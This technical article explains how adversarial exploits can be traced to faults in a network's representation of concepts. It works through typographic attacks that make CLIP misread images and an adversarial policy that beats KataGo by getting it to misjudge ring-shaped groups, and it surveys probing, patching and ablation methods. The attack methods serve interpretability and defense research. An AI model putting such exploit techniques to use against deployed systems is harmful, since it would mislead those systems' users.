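# Tracing Adversarial Vulnerabilities to Concepts a Neural Network Fails to Represent

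## What it means for a network to lack a concept, and how that is tested

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical units. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data but don't write the network's rules by hand. An optimisation algorithm adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are mostly right. These networks can play Go and chess better than any human, label photographs and answer questions in ordinary language. They also fail in ways that an opponent can find and repeat. An adversarial input is one that someone has built or searched for to make a network fail, and an exploit is a method for producing such inputs on demand.

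Developers often fix exploits one at a time by training on the failures they already know about. But some families of exploits seem to share one cause, which is that the network lacks a concept the task requires or has a faulty version of it. A concept here is a property of the input that matters to the task, such as "this group of stones can be captured" or "this request is harmful". The case with the most evidence is KataGo, a very strong Go program that misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. A representational diagnosis is a claim that a family of exploits succeeds because of a specific fault in how the network represents a concept. Such a claim is hard to check because it requires looking inside the network with methods that can mislead their users in known ways.

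### A cat with "Goose" written on it

CLIP is a family of image models that learn from pictures paired with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP converts the photograph and each candidate label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose list is closest to the photograph's. Many chatbots that accept images use a CLIP encoder to process them. In an example from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), adding the word "Goose" to a photograph of a cat usually makes CLIP classify the cat as a goose.

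This is called a typographic attack, and the word, its lettering, its position and the object can all vary. On RTA-100, a benchmark of such attacks, a large version of CLIP named the object in 53.4% of cases and the written word in 42.0%. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also tried the attack on a CLIP-based medical model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, and the added text cut the model's accuracy by up to 22%.

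A defender who knows only individual examples of an attack can do little more than block them or train on them, and a filter against the word "Goose" does not stop an attacker who switches to "Banana". But if a single mechanism carries written words of every kind into CLIP's answer, changing that mechanism should weaken attacks that use words nobody has tried yet. If the diagnosis is wrong, the developer will work on the wrong repair and may believe that it covers a whole family of attacks when it covers only the ones in the test set.

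### Four faults

For each input, every unit in a network outputs a number called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, written *h* below. A representation of a concept is a pattern in these activations that varies with the concept and from which an observer can read it. The pattern can be in a single unit, but it is often a direction in activation space that spans many units. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

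Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and should detect white gills under the cap as a warning sign. It can fail with the concept "white gills" in four ways, each of which needs a different repair.

The concept may be **absent**, meaning that nothing in the activations distinguishes white gills from brown ones. If every photograph shows only the top of the cap, more photographs of the same kind won't help, and the designer has to supply a new input, such as a second picture from below. If the gills are visible but their colour never mattered in the training set, the designer has to add data in which it does.

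The concept may be **approximated**, meaning that the network encodes it with a rule that fails on rare inputs. For example, the network might respond to pale pixels beneath the cap. This rule works in daylight but fails under a yellow lamp, so an attacker can exploit it with such a lamp. If this diagnosis is correct, training on the rare cases will extend the rule, although training on images lit by yellow lamps may still leave it failing under green ones.

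Theory gives some reason to expect this fault to be common. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the thing modelled and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but mostly through locally reliable fragments with few general principles to unify them. For example, in a common type of network, each unit outputs zero if its summed input is negative and otherwise passes the sum through unchanged. The whole network therefore divides its input space into regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. A good fit in regions with many training examples does not guarantee a good fit in a region with very few.

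The concept may be **unused**, meaning that the network reliably encodes white gills under any lighting but its later layers don't use the information. Extra photographs meant to teach the concept would not help, because what's missing is a connection between the concept and the output. The repair is to retrain the later layers or add a component that reads the concept and acts on it.

The concept may instead be **outweighed**. White gills push the verdict towards "poisonous", but a shopping basket in the background pushes it harder towards "edible", because the baskets in the training photographs mostly held shop mushrooms. The repair is to weaken the basket's influence.

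These distinctions are useful because a defence that suits one fault can be useless against another. Real networks will not always fit one description neatly, however. There is no clear boundary between an approximation that often fails and a missing concept, and a network can encode a concept in one layer and lose it by a later one.

### Reading a concept with a probe

The usual test for the presence of a concept is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes

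p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each unit in the layer, and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so *p* can be read as the probability that the concept is present. The researcher gathers inputs with known labels, records the activations, fits *w* and *b*, and measures accuracy on inputs not used in the fitting.

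Suppose a layer of the mushroom network has two units, and fitting the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A photograph with white gills produces the activations (1.2, 0.4). The sum is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. A photograph with brown gills produces (0.3, 0.9), which gives a sum of −0.8 and a p of about 0.31. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies both photographs correctly.

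Hufe and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on every layer of several CLIP models, using photographs with a wrong word pasted on. One set predicted the object and the other predicted the word. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, much higher in the second half of the network, and above 99% at the final layer of every model. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across layers. The models therefore still seem to represent the object despite the wrong word, which is evidence against a missing concept as the cause of the vulnerability.

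A high score still needs a baseline, because a powerful probe may learn the task itself even if the network doesn't represent the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed the language model ELMo for part of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as tag 17 in every sentence. The random tags have no grammatical content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

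A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the control shows that the larger one could have achieved most of its score by memorising.

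Control tasks assume that random labels cannot already be present in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. In that paper, a probe that looked selective by other measures still scored 74.48% on random tags, perhaps because the activations identify the word and the word determines the tag. A control also has to account for the particular shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an internal state, copied from a language model's written-out reasoning, will help the model to answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might score well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on did better with the true labels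 than with the shuffled ones.

To test what training contributed, researchers can also fit the same probes to a network with the same architecture whose weights are still at their random starting values. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) applies this test to SynFlowNet, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) that builds candidate drug molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. The result cast doubt on earlier evidence that the network had learned chemistry. That evidence came from linear probes, which could read properties such as size, polarity and the presence of halogens from the network's activations for 32,054 molecules, several of them almost perfectly, while probes with random labels stayed at chance.

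The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, the share of variance explained was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. The molecule's structure is part of the network's input, and even random layers preserve enough of it for a linear probe to predict these properties. Only the trained network generates good molecules, so training clearly changed something that the probes did not detect. A S and colleagues tested only one random starting point, but testing more is unlikely to turn the 0.005 gap for drug-likeness into an important one.

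A probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the concept in its training examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe for malicious requests, trained on the activations of the language model Gemma-3-4b-it, that scored 99.6% on data like its own training data. It scored only 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, so it had not learned to detect harmfulness in general. This problem matters for exploits because they are by design unlike ordinary inputs. When a probe fails on an exploit, the network may have failed to represent the concept, or the probe may have failed to detect it, and the researcher has to find out which.

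### Two inferences that fail

A failed probe does not show that a network lacks a concept, because the network may encode the concept in a form that the probe cannot read. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes early studies that inferred a concept's absence from a failed probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, lists this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing.

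A linear probe can fail to detect a concept even when the activations fully determine it. Suppose two units are each either off (0) or on (1), and the concept holds when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 to get the two positive cases right. It would also need b < 0 for the case where both units are off, and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the case where both are on. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than −b, which is positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, although a probe with a hidden layer can.

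A bigger probe may compute the concept itself, so its success doesn't show that the network represents the concept. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to start with simple probes, use control tasks, and be wary when only a nonlinear probe works. A good case that the network lacks a concept therefore requires several kinds of probe to fail at many layers, with plenty of data. The case is stronger if the network also behaves as though the concept were missing.

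The opposite mistake is to conclude from a successful probe that the network uses the concept. Belinkov attributes this problem to the method, because researchers train the probe separately and score it without regard to the network's own task. His review covers two experiments that illustrate the problem. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so a model had no reason to learn it, but probes could still detect it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that removing the properties probes read most accurately did not always reduce its performance the most. Similarly, probes can read the board accurately in some board-game models that output illegal moves.

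Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues, whose work is also in Belinkov's review, used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. But researchers can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the model uses what the probe found.

### Changing the activations and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the network's representation of it and check whether the output changes accordingly. They usually begin with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ as little as possible apart from the concept. For a typographic attack, that could be the same photograph with and without the written word. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and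 concern a landmark's location, so little differs besides the landmark.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activations with the saved values. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark, and the model uses it. Repeating the procedure for other components gives a map of where the information travels. The map depends on the pair of prompts, so replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language.

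The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a run that goes right into a run that goes wrong tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the correct behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not repair the output, but damaging A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone repairs the output, but damaging A alone has no effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the results can also vary with the measure of success and the method of corrupting the input. One patching experiment with one set-up is therefore weak evidence.

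Ablation needs no second input. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and sees what stops working. This is less precise than using a second input, because it removes everything the component carries. An ablation with no visible effect also doesn't prove that the component was unused, since backup components sometimes take over when an important one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

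A more surgical version removes only the direction that a probe has found. Barez and colleagues describe it under the name amnesic probing:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w.

In the mushroom example, w · w is 5. The activations for white gills change from (1.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8), and those for brown gills from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.42, 0.84). The probe now returns the same value, about 0.38, for both photographs. If the network's outputs also change, it was probably relying on something in that direction. If they stay the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, so the negative result is again largely inconclusive. A positive result also has limits because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an intervention can affect several features at once and produce the expected behaviour in an unintended way.

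These tests require researchers to know which concept to look for, but sparse features offer a way to search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder similarly uses a few directions at a time to predict a component's output from its input. Each direction, or feature, is active on few inputs, and those inputs often have something obvious in common. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to typographic attacks. The researchers compared plain photographs with attacked copies, identified the features tied to written text, and suppressed them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one benchmark of attacks and from 66% to 72% on another.

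Features that are easy to interpret are not always stable across training runs. A S and colleagues found separate features for iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine in SynFlowNet, and the more substantial of their single-feature ablations damaged the targeted property 8 to 23 times as much as the others. But when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, most of the features did not reappear. The average best match between the two dictionaries had a cosine similarity of 0.237, hardly above the 0.214 for random directions, and fewer than 3% of features matched at 0.5 or better. A single feature with a convincing label therefore needs further testing.

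In clean cases, the four faults should leave different traces in these experiments:

| Fault | Probe on ordinary inputs | Probe on the exploit's inputs | Changing the concept's representation | Repair to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No better than baselines | No better than baselines | Nothing there to change | New data or a new input |
| Approximated | Accurate | Inaccurate | Output follows | Training on the rare cases |
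| Unused | Accurate | Accurate | Output stays the same | A connection from the concept to the output |
| Outweighed | Accurate | Accurate | Output moves, but a competing signal moves it more | A weaker competing signal |

### When a diagnosis counts as predictive

The typographic attack looks like a case of an outweighed concept, and interventions on CLIP mostly support that reading. CLIP's encoder contains attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image and into a summary vector for the whole. Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on it. A few heads in the second half of the network attended to the text more than the rest did. Reducing those heads' attention to the image weakened the attacks, and increasing it strengthened them. Disconnecting the heads, at most 10.1% of the total,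 from the summary vector raised accuracy by up to 22 points on attacked photographs from ImageNet-100, a standard image set, and lowered it by less than one point on the unaltered ones.

Part of that gain was built into the method, which kept a head on the list only if removing it helped on attacked training images. Removing the same heads also added between 9 and 31 points on three collections of real-world attacks, which is stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues later ranked heads with a score that needs only unlabelled images, without testing each removal in turn. On the large CLIP model mentioned earlier, their intervention raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.2% and reduced the share of answers that matched the written word from 42.0% to 14.4%.

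Yet a defence that does not target these heads also works. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token for the text side of CLIP. In Hufe and colleagues' own comparison, it did worse than their method on two of three benchmarks of real attacks but far better on the third, 82.8% against 60.6%. A repair's success therefore does not confirm the diagnosis that inspired it, because the repair may work for other reasons.

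Finding the right location in a network does not guarantee a good repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this on facts stored in language models, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to pick out layers that seem to hold a fact. The tracing results gave no useful indication of which layer to edit, and an edit in one layer could override information in another.

Hufe and colleagues warned that their defence might do less for chatbots that accept images, because these use the vectors for individual patches of the image as well as the summary vector. About a year later, Liu and colleagues applied their own version of the defence to the image encoders of seven such models, and average accuracy under attack improved by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. The warning was broadly right, but the reason behind it remains untested, because Liu and colleagues silenced the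 heads for the patches as well and the gains were still small.

A diagnosis counts as predictive when its proponents name, before the test, one defence that should work and one that should not. The second prediction is needed because almost any extra training makes a network somewhat more robust, so correctly predicting an improvement is weak evidence for the diagnosis. For typographic attacks, the diagnosis implies that silencing the heads that carry text should help, and that silencing the same number of heads with low text scores should not. It also implies that training on thousands more photographs of cats without writing on them should make little difference, because the model already represents cats well. The rival defences should get equal resources and face the same attacks, including new ones that an attacker designs after seeing the repair. Hufe and colleagues did not test such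 new attacks, arguing that written words give an attacker no gradient to follow, but an attacker can also search by trial and error. If the extra cat photographs protected CLIP as well as silencing the text heads did, the diagnosis would have failed, even if the probes were accurate.

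## KataGo and cyclic groups: where the misjudgement arises

Go suits a study of faulty concepts because its rules determine whether a claim about a position is true, such as whether White can capture a given group of black stones. A program that gets this wrong about a large group usually loses the game. An expert can also change a single stone and know what difference it makes, so good minimal pairs are easier to build on a Go board than in a photograph.

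### The Go needed here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. At the end, each player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround, so one large capture can win a game that a player was losing badly.

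An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent can capture a group with a single one-point eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because a stone played in one eye leaves the other as a liberty, and the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can be sure of making them, and dead if it can't escape capture, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes surround each other, they are in a capturing race, and the group with more liberties usually wins. Much of Go therefore depends on counting liberties and eyes correctly.

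A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a closed loop. Every one-point eye has a small ring of stones around it, so small rings appear in every game. The exploit involves large rings, which enclose a group of enemy stones and cover a sizeable part of the board. A ring dies like any other group if the opponent surrounds it from outside and fills its liberties before it can capture something, connect to safety or make two eyes.

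### KataGo's network and search

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. The program combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Wu (2020) describes both parts in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

KataGo's network is convolutional. Its layers hold channels, which are maps with one number for every point on the board. A typical layer computes the new value at a point from only the old values in the 3-by-3 square around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Most of these layers come in pairs called residual blocks, so they can carry information from a stone at most two points per block. A few blocks also use global pooling, which takes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. Pooling can send a summary to the whole board in one step, but the summary doesn't preserve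 where each stone is.

The network's policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value output estimates the chance of winning. Another output predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. KataGo doesn't use these ownership predictions to choose moves, but they make training more efficient.

Wu also gave the network some facts that an ordinary algorithm can compute exactly. Three input maps mark stones in groups with one, two and three liberties respectively. No input map distinguishes a group with four liberties from a group with twenty, so the network has to compute larger counts itself.

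The search grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. At each step down the tree, it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after *c*, P(c) is the policy's probability for *c*, N(c) is the number of times the search has already tried *c*, and N is the total for all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours plausible moves that have had little attention. The number of visits is the number of positions that KataGo examines before it moves.

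KataGo learns by playing against itself. The policy learns to match the search's choices, and the value output learns to predict who won. The network therefore trains mostly on positions that two copies of KataGo tend to reach.

### Training an opponent for one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of it, the victim. The adversary played only against the victim and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

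The adversary's search also differed from KataGo's. A Go program normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy. This required Wang and colleagues to run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but the method doesn't use the network's weights.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks, compared with the victim's 40, and started from random weights. It would have lost almost every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against weak early versions. Whenever it won often enough, they matched it against a stronger version or one with more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

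The first adversary they trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent early passing and trained a new adversary, which found the cyclic exploit. That run used about 14% as much computation as the victim's own training, and about 1 million games against KataGo's 57 million. The exploit also works when the passing rule is switched off, as it was in these matches:

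| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits it plays better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

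The adversary is nevertheless a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Over more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, it ranked at around 17 kyu, which is novice level. Since it loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats every human, it must be exploiting something particular to KataGo.

### How a game unfolds

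An expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so weakly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeded 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board, a shape that a strong player would consider dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary began to encircle KataGo's surrounding stones, closing them in over more than 100 moves while they joined up into a closed loop.

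KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. The expert judged that any human of KataGo's usual strength would have found the saving moves easily, and that even someone who had played for a few months might have. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, which lost it the game.

The adversary wins and loses by large margins because the result depends on one capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, has eight sample games against KataGo with 10 million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

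For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually, which shows that a neural network can learn to judge these positions better than KataGo.

This error also explains why search helps less than one might expect. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture is eight moves away and the network rates every earlier position as safe, nothing in the formula above directs visits towards a defensive move. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary adapted to opponents that search more. In games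 against the low-search victim, the capture came an average of 6.36 moves after the victim's last chance to win. In games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.36 moves. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

People can use the exploit too. The team's expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, when each was using 100,000 visits. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its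 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's success suggests that Leela Zero has a similar weakness and that the adversary's way of reaching it was tuned to KataGo.

### Wu's hypothesis: counting round the ring

In an online discussion in 2023, Wu proposed an explanation based on how convolution works. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so a network has to count the liberties of a long group step by step. A natural method is to pass a running count along the stones in each direction. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and the count arriving from the east is three, the count passed on to the west is four.

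This method works on any group whose connections branch like a tree, because a message that travels away from a liberty never comes back to it. On a ring the message does come back, so the method counts each liberty again on every circuit unless the message carries a record of the liberties already counted.

The following example is an illustration and not a measurement of KataGo. Take 12 stones in a ring, numbered 0 to 11, with three liberties in all, each next to a different stone. Let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties that touch stone *i*, and let R(i, t) be the count that reaches stone *i* from one side after *t* steps. Then

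R(i, 0) = 0 and R(i, t) = R(i−1, t−1) + ℓ(i−1).

The count from the other side, L(i, t), follows the same rule in reverse, and the estimate at stone *i* is ℓ(i) + R(i, t) + L(i, t).

If the 12 stones form an open line, the messages stop at the ends. After at most 11 steps, every stone has the correct total of 3, and further steps don't change it. In the ring, stone 0 comes after stone 11, so the messages keep going round. After 12 steps, the messages reaching a stone from each direction have gone round once and add up to 3. After 36 steps, they have gone round three times and add up to 9, so a stone with no liberty of its own has a total of 18 from the two directions. The rule therefore makes a group with 3 liberties look very secure.

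The example also shows why more layers would not help. A message takes up to 11 steps to travel along the line of 12 stones, but in the ring the two messages start to overlap at the sixth step, when both reach the stone on the far side. A network deep enough to use this rule on long lines will therefore overcount on rings of the same length. KataGo's 40 blocks allow up to about 80 steps, although each layer has its own weights, so the layers need not all perform the same addition.

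Wu argues that training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better rule. Small rings are common, and a few layers can process the whole shape at once. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and in professional play they are rare enough to be reported in Go news. A rule that tracks where each count came from would be harder to learn and take up capacity the network can use elsewhere. Wu was more than 70% confident that this is broadly what happens.

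Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. One participant in the discussion doubted his explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the enclosed group doesn't cause the misjudgement. When he changed a position so that the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves but the inner group stayed just as firmly enclosed, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside or were shared with the group inside. He also ran test positions through Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups.

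These edits show that closing the ring triggers the error, but not that the error consists of counting liberties twice. KataGo's inputs give some reason to doubt that it literally does this. In the example, the input maps would mark every stone in the ring as belonging to a group with three liberties, so the network would receive the correct count as input. In the actual games, KataGo's estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. By then the ring can have very few liberties left, and the inputs mark that low count too.

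Expert players rarely rely on a group's raw liberty count. They care about how many moves the opponent would need to capture the group, which can be more than its number of liberties if some of those moves need preparation. Wu expects networks to track something closer to this number of moves, which none of their inputs provides.

For that reason he has recommended that researchers look at eyes instead. He says the networks make the same mistake with eyes, where it should be easier to study. Under the rule in the example, a ring with one eye would count two eyes after a single circuit, one from each direction. In the training data, groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive whatever surrounds them, so the network would learn to treat such a group as safe. Overcounting liberties has less predictable effects, because the value of a liberty depends on the groups nearby. The eye explanation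 also fits the input maps better. A group with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties is safe with only two liberties, so a low liberty count in the maps would not correct the mistake.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the fault in KataGo's activations. They ran the network without search and recorded the output of the main convolutional layers, from the input layer through the 40 blocks to the end of the shared trunk. They used three minimal pairs of positions, each with one position where the ring is closed and one where it is not, plus a control pair.

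| Pair | What changes | True state of the group | Standout channels in layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves available | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead in both | Clear difference |
| From a human's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead in both | Clear difference |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Alive in both | Visible but fainter |
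| Control, from the same game as the third pair | One stone moves, with the ring broken both times | Unchanged | No unusual difference |

In the three test pairs, the change does not affect the liberty counts, the life or death of any group, or the best next moves, and it changes the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards in each of the first two pairs very differently, which confirms Wu's observation in a more controlled test.

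To look for the layers involved, the researchers first compared how different versions of the network processed the same closed-ring position from the human's game. They used nine checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training: the one they had attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones, at roughly equal intervals. The last two were saved after Wu had begun adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training. For each layer, the researchers found the largest difference in activation between each checkpoint and the attacked one, and divided it by the attacked network's largest activation in that layer.

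The checkpoints' activations hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that, the newest checkpoint began to diverge from the others, with a pronounced gap at around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. When the researchers first averaged the activations within each channel, both checkpoints trained on cyclic positions separated from the rest after layer 21. The other six stayed closer to the attacked network throughout, so ordinary training over similar intervals doesn't account for the change.

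The researchers next examined the 256 individual channels of layer 26. In two or three of them, the attacked network and the newest checkpoint differed across the entire board. The two clearest appear in the plots as M4 and K15. The researchers then compared the closed ring with the broken one in the attacked network alone. The same channels stood out in all three test pairs but not in the control pair. Layer 25 showed no comparable pattern. A few channels in early layers also differed across the whole board, but the overall differences in those layers were small.

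Two separate comparisons, one between versions of the network and one between positions, lead to the same few channels out of 256. The control pair makes it unlikely that just any small change to the board would have had this effect. But the analysis covers only a handful of positions, two of the four pairs come from the same game, and the estimate of which layers matter rests on one position. The evidence is all correlational. Wang and colleagues did not patch or ablate M4 or K15, so nobody knows whether changing these channels would change KataGo's evaluation.

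According to "Tracing Adversarial Vulnerabilities to Concepts a Neural Network Fails to Represent", the channels in layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, since the checkpoints already differ several layers earlier. The error may even begin before layer 11, where the checkpoints show no change. Comparing checkpoints shows where extra training changed the network's response, and training can correct an early miscount by adding a later adjustment.

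M4 and K15 may carry the network's overall evaluation of the game. The sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is, as expected if they encode whether the player to move is ahead. The differences in activation cover the whole board, although the ring occupies only part of it, and global pooling could spread an evaluation this way. The difference is also fainter in the pair where the ring is alive and the network is right to rate it as safe. If so, the channels would respond to closed rings because closed rings change the evaluation. The control pair can't rule this out, because neither the ring nor the state of the game changes in it.

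Researchers could separate the two readings with a different control, a pair of positions without any large ring in which one stone decides whether an ordinary group lives or dies. If M4 and K15 differ there as well, they reflect the judgement of whether the group lives; otherwise, they have something to do with rings.

Activation patching from the broken ring into the closed one, one layer at a time and only at the ring's stones, could then find the earliest layer at which the patch corrects the evaluation. Wu's hypothesis also predicts that the error should appear in later layers as the ring grows, because a longer ring takes more steps to go round. His other evidence doesn't test this prediction.

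No published study seems to have done any of this for KataGo. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, Haoxing Du, who had been studying Leela Zero's network, mentioned that one research group had looked into liberty counting without getting very far. Du thought a rough explanation of the cyclic exploit was probably not hard to find.

### An absent concept or an approximate one

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. Their evidence is behavioural. New adversaries kept finding cyclic attacks that worked, even against versions of KataGo trained on many examples of them and against a program that used a transformer in place of convolutions.

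In the minimal pairs, KataGo's evaluation changes sharply when one stone closes the ring, even though every liberty count stays the same. Its activations must therefore carry some trace of the ring. If the claim that KataGo fails to represent cyclic groups means that nothing in the network varies with the shape, the minimal pairs contradict it.

But a network can react to closed rings without having a concept of a ring. In the worked example, no quantity represents "this group forms a loop", and no step in the rule checks for one. The ring only makes the count too high. KataGo may well lack a usable concept of a large ring, as Tseng and colleagues say, but it loses the game because it misjudges a different concept, "this group can be captured". KataGo clearly has a version of that concept, since it could not otherwise beat professionals. That version works for almost every group and fails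 on a rare kind, so the concept is approximated rather than absent.

No published probes test this diagnosis on KataGo, but ownership predictions are a rough substitute because they give the network's estimate of whether the stones at each point will survive. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three of its convolutional blocks replaced with transformer blocks, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers tested both on 24 games in which the adversary had played KataGo.

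In the paper's example, the convolutional network assigned the ring to the player who was about to lose it, and the hybrid network assigned it correctly. Over all 24 games, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. If the error is an average over points, a network that answered 0 for every point would score 1, because the true values are −1 and 1. By that measure, the convolutional network was confidently wrong much of the time, and the hybrid was on average still no better than always answering 0. When play continued from these positions, the adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the hybrid in 23.91%. The hybrid was also the stronger player in general, which may explain part of that gap.

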